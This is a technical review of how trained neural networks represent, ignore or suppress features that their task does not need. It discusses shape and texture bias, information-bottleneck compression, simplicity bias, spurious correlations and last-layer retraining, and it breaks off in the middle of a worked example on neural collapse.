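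Samanta and colleagues found that flexible probes could still detect traces of B, so the network had not erased it. If the same pressure acts in image classifiers, narrow layers should suppress non-target features more than wide layers do. This would fit Ravichander and colleagues' finding that smaller networks retained less of an irrelevant feature. Hermann and Lampinen used very narrow fully connected layers and leave the effect of width open.

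### Shape and texture in networks trained on photographs

ImageNet classifiers offer a more realistic test, although the features are harder to control. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) used images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. Earlier work had found that people usually call this a knife, while ImageNet networks tend to classify it as an elephant. The set has 1,200 images with 16 shapes and 16 textures, so chance accuracy for a probe is 6.25%.

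| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for shape | 77.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe for texture | 65.6% | 80.9% |
| Network's own answer matches the shape | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Network's own answer matches the texture | 32.1% | 44.9% |

The probes read AlexNet's convolutional layers and ResNet-50's last convolutional layer before pooling. Both networks represent far more about shape than their answers reflect. The gap exists partly because the probes were trained on these strange images, while the networks were trained only on ordinary photographs.

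After these layers, shape became harder to decode in both networks. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove it. They did not probe untrained networks in this experiment, but a comparison with Hermann and Lampinen's untrained AlexNet can partly substitute for that control. Through the fully connected layers of the trained AlexNet, decoding accuracy fell for shape and rose for texture. In the untrained AlexNet, every feature became harder to decode through the same layers. A general loss of information with depth therefore can't easily explain the opposite changes in the trained network, and training probably contributed to them.

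The fall in ResNet-50 is weaker evidence because it happens at the pooling step. Pooling has no weights to train, and it discards the arrangement of the activations even in an untrained network.

Hermann and colleagues also classified each image by its five nearest neighbours in a layer, leaving out images made from the same originals. In the penultimate layer of a related ResNet-50, the neighbours matched the texture for 60.5% of images and the shape for 4.3%. Features with high variance dominate the distances used to find neighbours. A linear probe can therefore decode shape even when shape has little effect on which images the layer places close together.

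Shape also helps to predict the ImageNet class, so it is not strictly a non-target feature here. The images also do not separate shape and texture perfectly. People identified the intended texture only 14.2% of the time, and the algorithm that made the images relies on a network trained on ImageNet. Researchers still disagree about whether these networks favour texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that they do not, based on tests that suppress one kind of information at a time, for example by shuffling image patches to break up the overall shape.

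### Is shape information early or late?

In apparent contrast, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, conclude that ImageNet networks encode most shape information in their last few layers. They used two measures. For the first, they made pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and pairs with the same texture but different shapes. If a neuron's responses to the two images are roughly Gaussian and have a correlation of ρ across pairs, they share at least −½ log(1 − ρ²) of mutual information. Islam and colleagues combined the correlations to estimate the share of neurons that encode each feature.

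For the second measure, they froze the network and trained a small convolutional probe to mark which pixels belong to an object. They trained a separate probe to name the object's class at each pixel as well. The last two columns below show how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Shape neurons | Texture neurons | Outline score | Outline and class score |
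|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 70.6 | 50.9 |

At the last stage of an untrained ResNet-50, the scores were 48.0 for outlines and 6.1 for outlines with classes. Training therefore enhanced both.

Most of the conflict with Hermann and colleagues arises because the two groups measured different things. Islam and colleagues measured only up to stage 5, which ends before the pooling step where Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 loses shape information. They also use "shape" to mean an object's silhouette, whatever the object is, while Hermann and colleagues use it to mean the category that the shape suggests, such as "knife". A network could locate an object's edges without making its category readable, and the early stages in the table do roughly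 that.

The share of neurons that encode a feature also does not measure how easily the feature can be decoded. The share of texture neurons falls from stage 1 to stage 5, yet in AlexNet texture became easier to decode with depth. Fewer neurons may represent a feature in a form that is easier to read out. Most shape neurons are in the last stage partly because that stage is larger. Stage 5 has 2,048 channels and stage 4 has 1,024, so shares of 17.0% and 15.3% amount to about 349 and 157 shape neurons.

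Some shape information is harder to decode by the last stage. A probe given stages 2 to 5 together scored 77.3 for outlines, compared with 70.6 for a probe given only stage 5. The earlier stages must provide details that the same kind of probe cannot extract from stage 5.

### Distractors that rise before they fall

A network may need to compute an irrelevant feature before suppressing it. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence of this in networks that play a game from the Lumosity brain-training programme. The player sees a group of birds and reports which way the middle one is facing. The surrounding birds, called flankers, may face another way. The group can appear in any of seven layouts, almost anywhere on the screen.

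Jaffe and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the choices and response times of each of 75 players, and then fitted linear classifiers to every layer. The classifiers decoded the middle bird's direction with 27% accuracy at the first layer, close to the 25% expected by chance, and at least 97% by the fourth. Two features irrelevant to the task, flanker direction and layout, were hard to decode at first, became much easier in the middle layers, and then became harder again. Position, also irrelevant, became steadily easier to decode until the second-to-last layer and slightly harder at the last.

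The networks seem to compute the direction of all the birds in a common format and only later separate the middle bird from the rest. To test this, Jaffe and colleagues compared the two classifiers' directions in activation space. They averaged the cosines of the angles between the two sets, so 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Alignment was high at the third layer and fell afterwards. If the output depends only on activity along one direction, a flanker signal at an angle θ to that direction affects the output in proportion to cos θ. At 90 degrees the signal has no effect, although a probe can still decode the flankers perfectly.

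This geometry predicted behaviour better than decodability did. Networks whose later layers kept the two sets more closely aligned made more of the errors that flankers cause. Decoding accuracy for flanker direction had no significant positive relationship with those errors at any layer. A network can apparently protect its output from a distractor by making the distractor's representation perpendicular to the target's, without removing it.

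Flankers slow people down and cause mistakes, so some information about them is useful to a network that imitates people. Jaffe and colleagues therefore trained another 75 networks on the correct answers alone. These networks also gained information about the distractors in their middle layers. In the fifth and sixth layers, flanker direction and position were about as decodable as in the networks that imitated people, but layout was notably less decodable. Training on the correct answers did not suppress all irrelevant features equally. The experiment has no untrained baseline, so it can't show how much of each curve comes from the architecture.

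### Features that grow more decodable with depth

Experiments on macaque monkeys published in 2016 found that later visual areas encode an object's position, size and pose more explicitly than earlier ones, even though these properties have little to do with what the object is. The images showed objects from eight categories at random positions, sizes and angles, on unrelated photographic backgrounds. All of these properties were more explicit in neurons of the inferior temporal cortex, near the top of the visual hierarchy, than in neurons of earlier areas. A neural network trained to name object categories showed the same pattern, with linear readouts of every property working best on its top hidden layer.

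Several other studies also suggest that trained networks keep features their task does not need. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work by Islam, Jia and Bruce as evidence that position remains decodable from trained convolutional networks. According to *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain*, location representations emerge in networks trained only on categories in much the same way as they do in people. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) compared networks trained to name categories with others trained to estimate properties such as position and pose. The two groups had very similar internal representations, especially in the early and middle layers, so much of the computation that helps with one task apparently helps with the other.

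Even simple features may survive to the top layers. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that orientation can be decoded from every examined stage of the macaque visual hierarchy, and that the top layers of deep networks also contain units that respond to orientation.

Other features do decline with depth. *Prune and distill* (2022) found that information about several visual features peaked in the early convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG-16. Single units carried little information about category for about half the network's depth, then carried more, with no such trend in a random network. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* found that, in scans of human brains, a measure of shape information fell from 18% to 10% along the visual pathway, while category information rose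 from −6% to 40%.

One reason for the difference may be how decodable each feature is before training. Finding the position of a boat in a cluttered photograph requires telling the boat from its background, which also helps to identify it as a boat. Training on categories can therefore make position more decodable as a side effect. Colour in the Trifeature images was already perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network, so its decoding accuracy could only stay the same or fall. This doesn't explain every case, because decoding accuracy for shape on those images started well below 100% and still fell.

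The comparisons also differ, since the 2016 result is based on comparing early areas or layers with late ones, while Hermann and Lampinen compare the same layer before and after training. In a trained network, a feature could be easier to decode from late layers than from early ones and still be harder to decode from those late layers than it was when the weights were random.

### Does training compress everything irrelevant?

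Probes test one named feature at a time. The *information bottleneck* theory makes a claim about all irrelevant information at once. In this theory, a good representation T of an input X keeps what is useful for predicting the label Y and discards the rest, by minimising

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how much accuracy counts relative to compression. Take the two random bits again, with y as the label and a as an independent non-target feature. A layer that contains (y, a) has 2 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label, so its score is 2 − β. A layer that contains only y scores 1 − β, which is lower for any β. The best representation therefore contains no information about a.

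*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) recounts that Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that training approaches this ideal in two phases, first fitting the labels and then compressing the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiments seemed to confirm the prediction. According to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), they also argued that compression was special to deep networks and helped explain why they perform well on new data.

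Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the compression phase depended on the activation function. A single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose its input x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we estimate the information in its output by sorting the output into bins of width 1/15. That gives 30 bins between −1 and 1, the number that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used.

| Output of the unit | Estimate with w = 1 | Estimate with w = 10 |
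|---|---|---|
| tanh(wx) | 4.5 bits | 2.3 bits |
| max(0, wx) | 2.8 bits | 4.6 bits |

The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so with the larger weight, 83% of the outputs fall into the two outermost bins and the estimate drops by about half. Yet the function is one-to-one, so the exact output determines x with either weight. The ReLU has no upper limit, so a larger weight spreads its outputs over more bins and the estimate rises. If weights grow during training, the tanh unit will appear to compress its input and the ReLU unit will not, although the larger weights don't change what an unlimited decoder could recover from either unit.

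This fits Saxe and colleagues' finding that their ReLU networks had no compression phase. Gabrié and colleagues replied in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress when the task includes irrelevant information. Their reply is compatible with Saxe and colleagues' result, because whether a network compresses may depend on how much unneeded information its inputs contain.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability* reports that Wickstrøm and colleagues found both phases in VGG-16 on a set of small photographs. But their estimates violated the data processing inequality at one layer. True mutual information cannot do that in a network without skip connections, so at least one estimate must have been wrong. Geiger concluded in a 2022 review that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) also attributes the inconsistent findings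 to the difficulty of estimating mutual information, and suggests that compression may be an artefact of activation functions such as tanh.

Two recent papers try to avoid the problem. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose activations take only two values, and only layers where the information can be estimated reliably. It concludes that compression does not necessarily go with better performance on new data. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory* instead uses a new measure, which shows clear compression phases in many settings where the standard one does not. This leaves open whether the original claim was right.

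Even a perfect estimate of I(X; T) could not show which features a network had suppressed. Hermann and Lampinen trained each Trifeature network on 3,430 images, and identifying one of them takes log₂ 3430 ≈ 11.7 bits. Shape has seven values, so it accounts for at most 2.8 of those bits. A layer could lose all of its information about shape while I(X; T) fell by less than a quarter. I(X; T) would fall by the same amount if the layer instead lost as many bits about the object's position and angle, even though shape remained perfectly decodable.

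## What happens to a complex feature when a simpler one also predicts the label?

Photographs of waterbirds usually show water, so a network can learn to identify waterbirds from the background alone. When a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label, networks tend to rely on the simple one, which is known as *simplicity bias*. In some experiments, even a nonlinear probe can barely detect the complex feature, while in others a probe can decode it almost perfectly, even though the network's output doesn't depend on it. The outcome depends on how often the simple feature mispredicts the label, how much harder the complex one is to compute, how noisy the labels are and how much training data there is.

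### Two features that predict the label equally well

Hermann and Lampinen made versions of their Trifeature images in which two features always went together. In one, each shape had its own colour, so all the triangles might be red and all the trapezoids orange. A network could get every label right from either feature. After training networks on these images, they fitted probes using images in which shape, colour and texture were independent.

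After this training, colour was almost perfectly decodable in AlexNet and shape was much less so. Shape predicted the label perfectly, but in the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer it was harder to decode than it had been with random weights. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was more decodable, and texture was harder to decode in the last convolutional layer than it had been with random weights. The order of decodability was the same in ResNet-50.

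In each pair, the network favoured the feature that probes could decode better before training. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest probing an untrained network to predict, with little compute, which features it will use after training. With only three features, though, the experiment can't show whether the network favoured colour because it was already decodable or because it is easy to learn.

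They also varied how closely the two features matched. One feature always determined the label, and the second agreed with it in between 10% of images (no relationship) and 90%. Training suppressed the second feature by about the same amount across most of this range, even as the match improved. Its decodability rose slightly above the untrained baseline only at 90%. This makes some sense, because once a network has learned a feature that always predicts the label, a second one adds no information about it.

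### An easy feature that is right less often

Relying on colour caused these networks no errors, because colour always matched the label. Hermann and Lampinen used 32-bit inputs to test what happens when the easy feature's reliability varies. The easy feature was the value of a single bit, which matched the label between 50% and 100% of the time. The hard feature was the XOR of two other bits, which matched the label 90% of the time. They trained five-layer networks on 256 examples.

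Suppose XOR predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and the easy feature 80% of the time, with independent errors. Only XOR is right on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of inputs, and only the easy feature is right on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The best rule therefore follows XOR whenever the two disagree, but the trained networks relied more on the easy feature.

Probes could decode XOR reliably only from networks that used it. A nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units, trained on 2,048 examples, did only slightly better than a linear one, so the networks had not re-encoded XOR in a form that linear probes miss. Probes recovered individual input bits better, with about 80% accuracy even when the feature a bit belonged to did not predict the label. But if a probe recovers each of the two XOR bits with 80% accuracy, and its errors are independent, it gets XOR right only when both guesses are right or both are wrong,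 which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A moderate loss of information about simple features can therefore become a large loss for a complex feature that depends on them.

### Never built, or built and then suppressed?

Hermann and Lampinen say that training suppressed both shape and XOR, but only shape became less decodable than it was in the untrained network. XOR was already at chance before training, so training could not make it less decodable, and the network never learned to represent it.

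Distinguishing these cases requires probing a network before, during and after training. Hermann and Lampinen did this for networks trained with an easy feature that matched the label 65% of the time. Before training, probes decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and XOR at chance. The easy feature became more decodable early in training, then less decodable as the networks learned XOR, though it stayed above chance. The networks thus enhanced the simple feature and then partly suppressed it.

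How to recover the complex feature depends on whether the network ever computed it. If an early layer computes it and a later layer loses it, a new classifier can use the early layer's output. If no layer computes it, a new classifier on top of the network has to compute it from whatever information about the input remains there.

### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. Their simplest feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separates the classes perfectly. A more complex feature, which also predicts the label perfectly, is a number whose range divides into five bands with alternating classes, so separating them takes four thresholds.

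To find out which features a trained network relied on, researchers shuffled one feature's values among the test inputs, which broke only that feature's connection with the label. Performance falls to chance if the network depends on that feature alone, and stays the same if the network doesn't use it.

In the most lopsided case, the inputs had one simple feature and 249 complex ones. When Shah and colleagues shuffled all 249 complex features, a network with 2,000 hidden units still separated the classes perfectly, but its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled only the simple one. Networks trained on data without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

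The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the photographs had no effect even on the networks' confidence, although one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

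In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, always did. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and got about 5% of the test inputs wrong. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not help.

These tests measure whether the network relies on a feature, not whether the feature can be decoded from its layers. If the penultimate layer represented all 249 complex features and the output gave them zero weight, the results would be the same. Shah and colleagues do have some evidence about the representation in one small case, a network with a single hidden layer trained on data with one simple feature and one complex feature with three bands. They prove that after a few steps of training, the weights on the simple feature are far larger than those on the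 complex one, which hardly move from their small random starting values, so this network never builds the complex feature.

### Ignored but still decodable

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the *core feature*, which defines the label. The background is a *spurious feature*, which does not define the label but is correlated with it in the training data. In the standard version, 95% of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, and the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has only 56 images.

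A network can have high average accuracy and still fail on rare groups, so Kirichenko and colleagues report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. They trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of the data and tested it on images of birds with their backgrounds and on the same birds against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
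|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With a 95% correlation, the network misclassified about a quarter of the worst group, but it classified almost all the same birds correctly when the background was removed. The class scores help explain this, because the score for a whole image was approximately the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird". Without the forest, the score is 2 and the network classifies the bird correctly.

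The results were similar when Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on whole images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone, which means the network relied partly on the bird. Correlation therefore explains the results on this dataset better than backgrounds being simpler than birds.

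### Retraining the last layer

If a network represents the core feature but gives it too little weight, changing the weights should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Train the network on all the training data in the usual way.
2. Discard the last linear layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take images that played no part in the training and select equal numbers from every group. In practice, keep the whole of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
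4. Run these images through the network, save the penultimate layer's activations, and rescale each one to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero.
6. Repeat the fit with ten random selections of images, average the weights, and use the result as the new last layer.

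The new layer is a linear probe for the core feature. The background no longer predicts the label in the selected images, so using it would not make the probe more accurate on them. The table compares the results with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce its loss on the worst group.

| Task (spurious feature) | Worst group before | Worst group after retraining | Worst group, group DRO |
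|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair or not (gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Relation between two sentences (negation) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comment or not (groups of people mentioned) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The improvement came with a drop in average accuracy on Waterbirds, from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps with typical images. This average weights each group by how common it was in training.

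When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the small balanced set, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. The retrained layer must therefore have used bird features that the network already had.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether methods such as group DRO produce better features or only weight them better. On Waterbirds, group DRO initially scored 90.6% and standard training 68.8%. After they retrained each model's last layer, group DRO scored 90.0% and standard training 91.1%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no specialised method beat standard training by more than one or two points after this retraining. The specialised methods' advantage apparently comes mostly from weighting features better.

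Retraining the last layer cannot undo every bias. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified by shape rather than texture in 21.4% of the images where the two conflicted. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images with altered textures, which raised the figure to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. This may be partly because the last layer receives the activations after pooling, where Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had found shape harder to decode.

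### Did the network learn the core feature from these data?

A network may have learned a decodable core feature during pretraining. The Waterbirds networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many species of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much this pretraining mattered.

| Network | Waterbirds, worst group after retraining | Blond hair, worst group after retraining |
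|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet, then on the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

For Waterbirds, the features came mostly from pretraining on ImageNet. A network trained only on ImageNet scored 88.7%, while one trained only on Waterbirds did barely better than guessing. The Waterbirds results therefore show that a network can keep a core feature it already has, but they are weak evidence about whether it would learn one when a simpler feature also predicts the label. Hair colour is better evidence of learning, because the network reached 85.0% without ImageNet pretraining.

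Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on Dominoes, images similar to those of Shah and colleagues. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature. The bottom half defined the label and, depending on the dataset, was a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the halves always matched in training, all three networks scored 0% on the worst group because they always predicted the label from the top half. Yet a linear probe on the penultimate layer decoded the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes. When the halves matched in 99% or 95% of the training images, the probe came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three datasets.

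Cars and trucks at full correlation were the exception. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves alone and then fitted probes for the bottom halves.

| Bottom half | Probe on a network that saw only top halves | Probe on a network trained on both halves, always matching |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same |
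| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same |

A network trained with cars and trucks in every image represented them no better than one never exposed to any. For this dataset, the reliance test and the probe both indicate that the network did not learn the complex feature. A probe did decode the clothes well, but it could do almost as well from features learned on handwritten digits, so its success does not show that the network learned anything about clothes.

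### Why the experiments disagree

The strength of the correlation explains much of the difference. Kirichenko and colleagues varied this strength in coloured images of handwritten digits, where the digit was the core feature and colour was the spurious one.

| Images with the usual colour for their class | Worst group, original network | Worst group, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
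| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

For comparison, a network trained without any correlation scored 94.5%. As the correlation rises, the network's reliance on the core feature drops sharply long before the feature becomes much harder to decode.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated how a learned spurious feature slows the learning of a core one. Suppose there are two classes and the spurious feature gives the right class for a share λ of the examples. A network that has learned only this feature does best by giving probability λ to the class it indicates. The push that each example gives to the weights is proportional to the probability the network still assigns to the wrong class. That probability is 1 − λ for the share λ of examples where the feature is right, and λ for the remaining 1 − λ. The average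 is

λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without the spurious feature, the network initially gives each class a probability of ½, so the average is ½. The spurious feature therefore multiplies the initial gradient for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ).

| λ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the core feature, relative to no correlation | 1 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0 |

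At λ = 1, no gradient is left for learning the core feature, which fits the car-and-truck result. At λ = 0.99, the gradient is small but not zero, and in simulations with an unlimited supply of new examples, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

A simpler spurious feature is learned sooner and so slows the learning of the core feature for longer. In the simulations, each feature was a parity, that is, whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. A parity of more bits is more complex. Simpler spurious parities delayed the learning of the core parity more, but even a spurious parity nearly as complex as the core one caused a noticeable delay. Most neurons specialised in one feature or the other, and those that had learned the spurious feature usually kept it. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on these neurons.

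With limited data, a network can also reduce its loss by memorising the exceptions to the simple feature. This may have happened in Shah and colleagues' experiment with a simple feature that was right 95% of the time. Their networks got 98% to 99.9% of the training examples right but only about 95% of the test examples. They must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new inputs, and they then had little loss left to reduce by learning the complex features.

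Label noise makes a further difference. On Waterbirds the bird always determines the label, while the background is wrong 5% of the time. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, asked what happens if the core feature is noisy too. In their model, a two-layer linear network predicts a number y from a core feature with noise variance η²_core and a spurious feature with noise variance η²_spu. The training loss is lowest when the network averages the two features and gives the core one a weight of

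α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

This is the usual rule for combining two noisy measurements, which gives more weight to the less noisy one. If the spurious feature has four times the noise variance of the core feature, α = 0.8, and Ye and colleagues prove that with enough training and a retrained last layer, the error is at most 1.25 times the lowest possible. If the core feature has four times the noise variance of the spurious one, α = 0.2. The retrained last layer then has to magnify a weak core signal, which also magnifies the noise from the spurious feature, so the error can be far above the minimum. In experiments on Dominoes images with a network pretrained on ImageNet, training made the core feature easier to recover when it was less noisy than the spurious feature, but left the network with worse features than it started with when the core feature was noisier.

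Noise alone can't explain the result of Hermann and Lampinen's binary task, however. The easy feature mispredicted the label 20% of the time and the XOR feature only 10%, yet the network favored the easy one. Ye and colleagues' model treats both features as linear, so it leaves out differences in complexity.

### How much data does a complex feature need?

Marty and colleagues combine complexity, reliability and the amount of data in one formula. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. If a rule takes L bits to describe and leaves an average of D bits of uncertainty about each label, then describing N labels takes

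L + N·D

bits. A simple rule has a small L and, if it is often wrong, a large D. A complex rule that is more often right has a larger L and a smaller D. It becomes the better choice when N exceeds

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

They estimate L by training a network on data in which only one feature predicts the label and adding up its extra loss as it learns. Voita and Titov calculate description length for probes in the same kind of way.

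The formula plausibly explains several results above. In the binary task, when the easy feature is right 80% of the time, it leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each label, while XOR, right 90% of the time, leaves 0.47. XOR therefore saves about 0.25 bits per label, or 65 bits over 256 examples. If XOR takes over 65 bits more to learn than the easy feature, the easy one is the better choice. When both features are always right, the complex one saves nothing however many examples there are, so the network should never switch to it.

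It also suggests how Shah and colleagues' networks could have had enough data to learn the complex features alone but not enough to use them when a simple feature was also present. Their noisy simple feature is uninformative for 10% of the examples and always right for the rest, which leaves an average of 0.1 bits of uncertainty per label. A complex feature therefore removes only 0.1 bits per label when the simple feature is present, compared with a full bit when it is absent, so the network may need up to ten times as many examples before switching to the complex feature is worthwhile.

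Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that classified coloured digits as smaller or greater than 5. The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to the digit's shape when they had more. Across tasks with different amounts of noise and complexity, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, not suddenly as the theory predicts.

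More data sometimes reduced reliance on the core feature. In a second set of tasks, small watermarks indicated an image's source, which helped to predict its label. The watermarks were harder to learn than the digits, which were the core feature. Reliance on the digits peaked at an intermediate amount of data and then fell as the networks learned the watermarks. So when a spurious feature is more complex than the core one, networks trained on less data rely on it less.

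The theory could also explain the effect of ImageNet pretraining in the Waterbirds experiments. A pretrained network already has features for birds, so learning to use them takes fewer bits. But Marty and colleagues shuffled features, as Shah and colleagues did, to measure how much the networks relied on them, so their results do not show whether the digits were decodable before the networks began to use them. Their candidate rules also use one feature each, whereas real networks often combine several partly reliable ones.

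### Removing the simple feature during training

If a simple feature prevents a network from learning a complex one, then removing the simple feature should help. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, do this without being told which feature is the simple one. They attach a small auxiliary classifier to an intermediate layer and alternate between two kinds of training:

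1. Train the main network on the labels as usual. At the same time, train the auxiliary classifier to predict the labels from its layer, without letting its errors change the main network. It learns to use whatever predictive features the early layers already provide.
2. After a few dozen batches, freeze the auxiliary classifier and adjust only the layers below it, so that it gives every class the same probability. With n classes, this means minimising the cross-entropy between its output and (1/n, …, 1/n).

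The second step makes the early layers drop the features that the auxiliary classifier had found, so the later layers have to use other features. Attaching the auxiliary classifier to an earlier layer, or making it smaller, restricts the sieve to simpler features.

Tiwari and Shenoy probed each layer of networks trained on digits paired with cars and trucks. With standard training, probes could partly decode the photograph, the complex feature, from the early layers. Later layers suppressed this information, so the digit dominated and probes could no longer decode the photograph. Training may not have produced the information in the early layers, because even random layers preserve much of their input. With the sieve, the digit became less decodable in the early layers and the photograph more decodable in the later ones. In networks trained to recognise hair colour, the sieve similarly made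 gender less decodable and hair colour more so.

The gains in accuracy were uneven. In the first two rows of the table, the simple feature is random at test time, so only the complex one helps predict the label.

| Test | Standard training | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|
| Digit shape, with colour random | 57.0% | 99.5% |
| Car or truck, with digit random | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| Human activities on unusual backgrounds | 35.3% | 65.8% |
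| Hair colour, average over groups | 70.3% | 89.0% |
| Animals, including in unfamiliar settings | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Photographs chosen because ImageNet models get them wrong | 24.9% | 40.0% |

The sieve hardly helped with the cars and trucks. The four-point improvement is smaller than the variation between runs, and the result is far below the 95.4% that GoogLeNet reached on the photographs alone. The networks in the last four rows started from ImageNet weights, so the sieve may have helped them use complex features they already had. The digit shapes show that the sieve can sometimes help a network learn a feature from scratch, but digits are much easier to tell apart than cars and trucks.

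The sieve also depends on the validation images used to choose its settings, such as where to attach the auxiliary classifier and how strongly to suppress what it finds. For the first two rows of the table, Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings using images in which the simple feature was random, which indirectly specifies the feature to remove. When they instead randomised the complex feature in the validation images, the sieve produced networks that relied on the simple one. For the human activities, they validated on ordinary training images and still improved accuracy by 30 points. When they validated on a fifth of the test images, which have unusual backgrounds, the sieve's accuracy rose further, to 72.1%, and that of standard training rose from 35.3% to 51.9%.

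## Why do later layers lose what earlier layers made decodable?

A classifier could get every label right even if all photographs of cats produced identical activations in its penultimate layer. Training moves the later layers towards that state, so differences within a class shrink, and features that vary within classes become harder to decode. Pooling and narrow layers discard information whatever their weights are, so not all of the loss comes from learning. The effect is large in networks trained on small images with few classes, and absent from most of the standard ImageNet models that researchers have tested for it.

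### Inputs of the same class become alike

Late in training, the penultimate representations of each class contract towards their average, while the averages of different classes move apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it *neural collapse*. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, measure how far it has gone at any layer with the ratio

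C = within-class variance / between-class variance

The within-class variance is the average squared distance from a representation to its class average. The between-class variance is the average squared distance from a class average to the overall average. At full collapse, C is 0.

Suppose a network learns to label photographs as animals or vehicles. The animals are half cats and half dogs, and the vehicles are half cars and half trucks. Layer 1 represents cats as (1, 1), dogs as (1, −1), cars as (−1, 1) and trucks as (−1, −1). The first number gives the label, and the second separates cats from dogs and cars from trucks. Each later layer copies the first number and divides the second by √10, or about 3.16.

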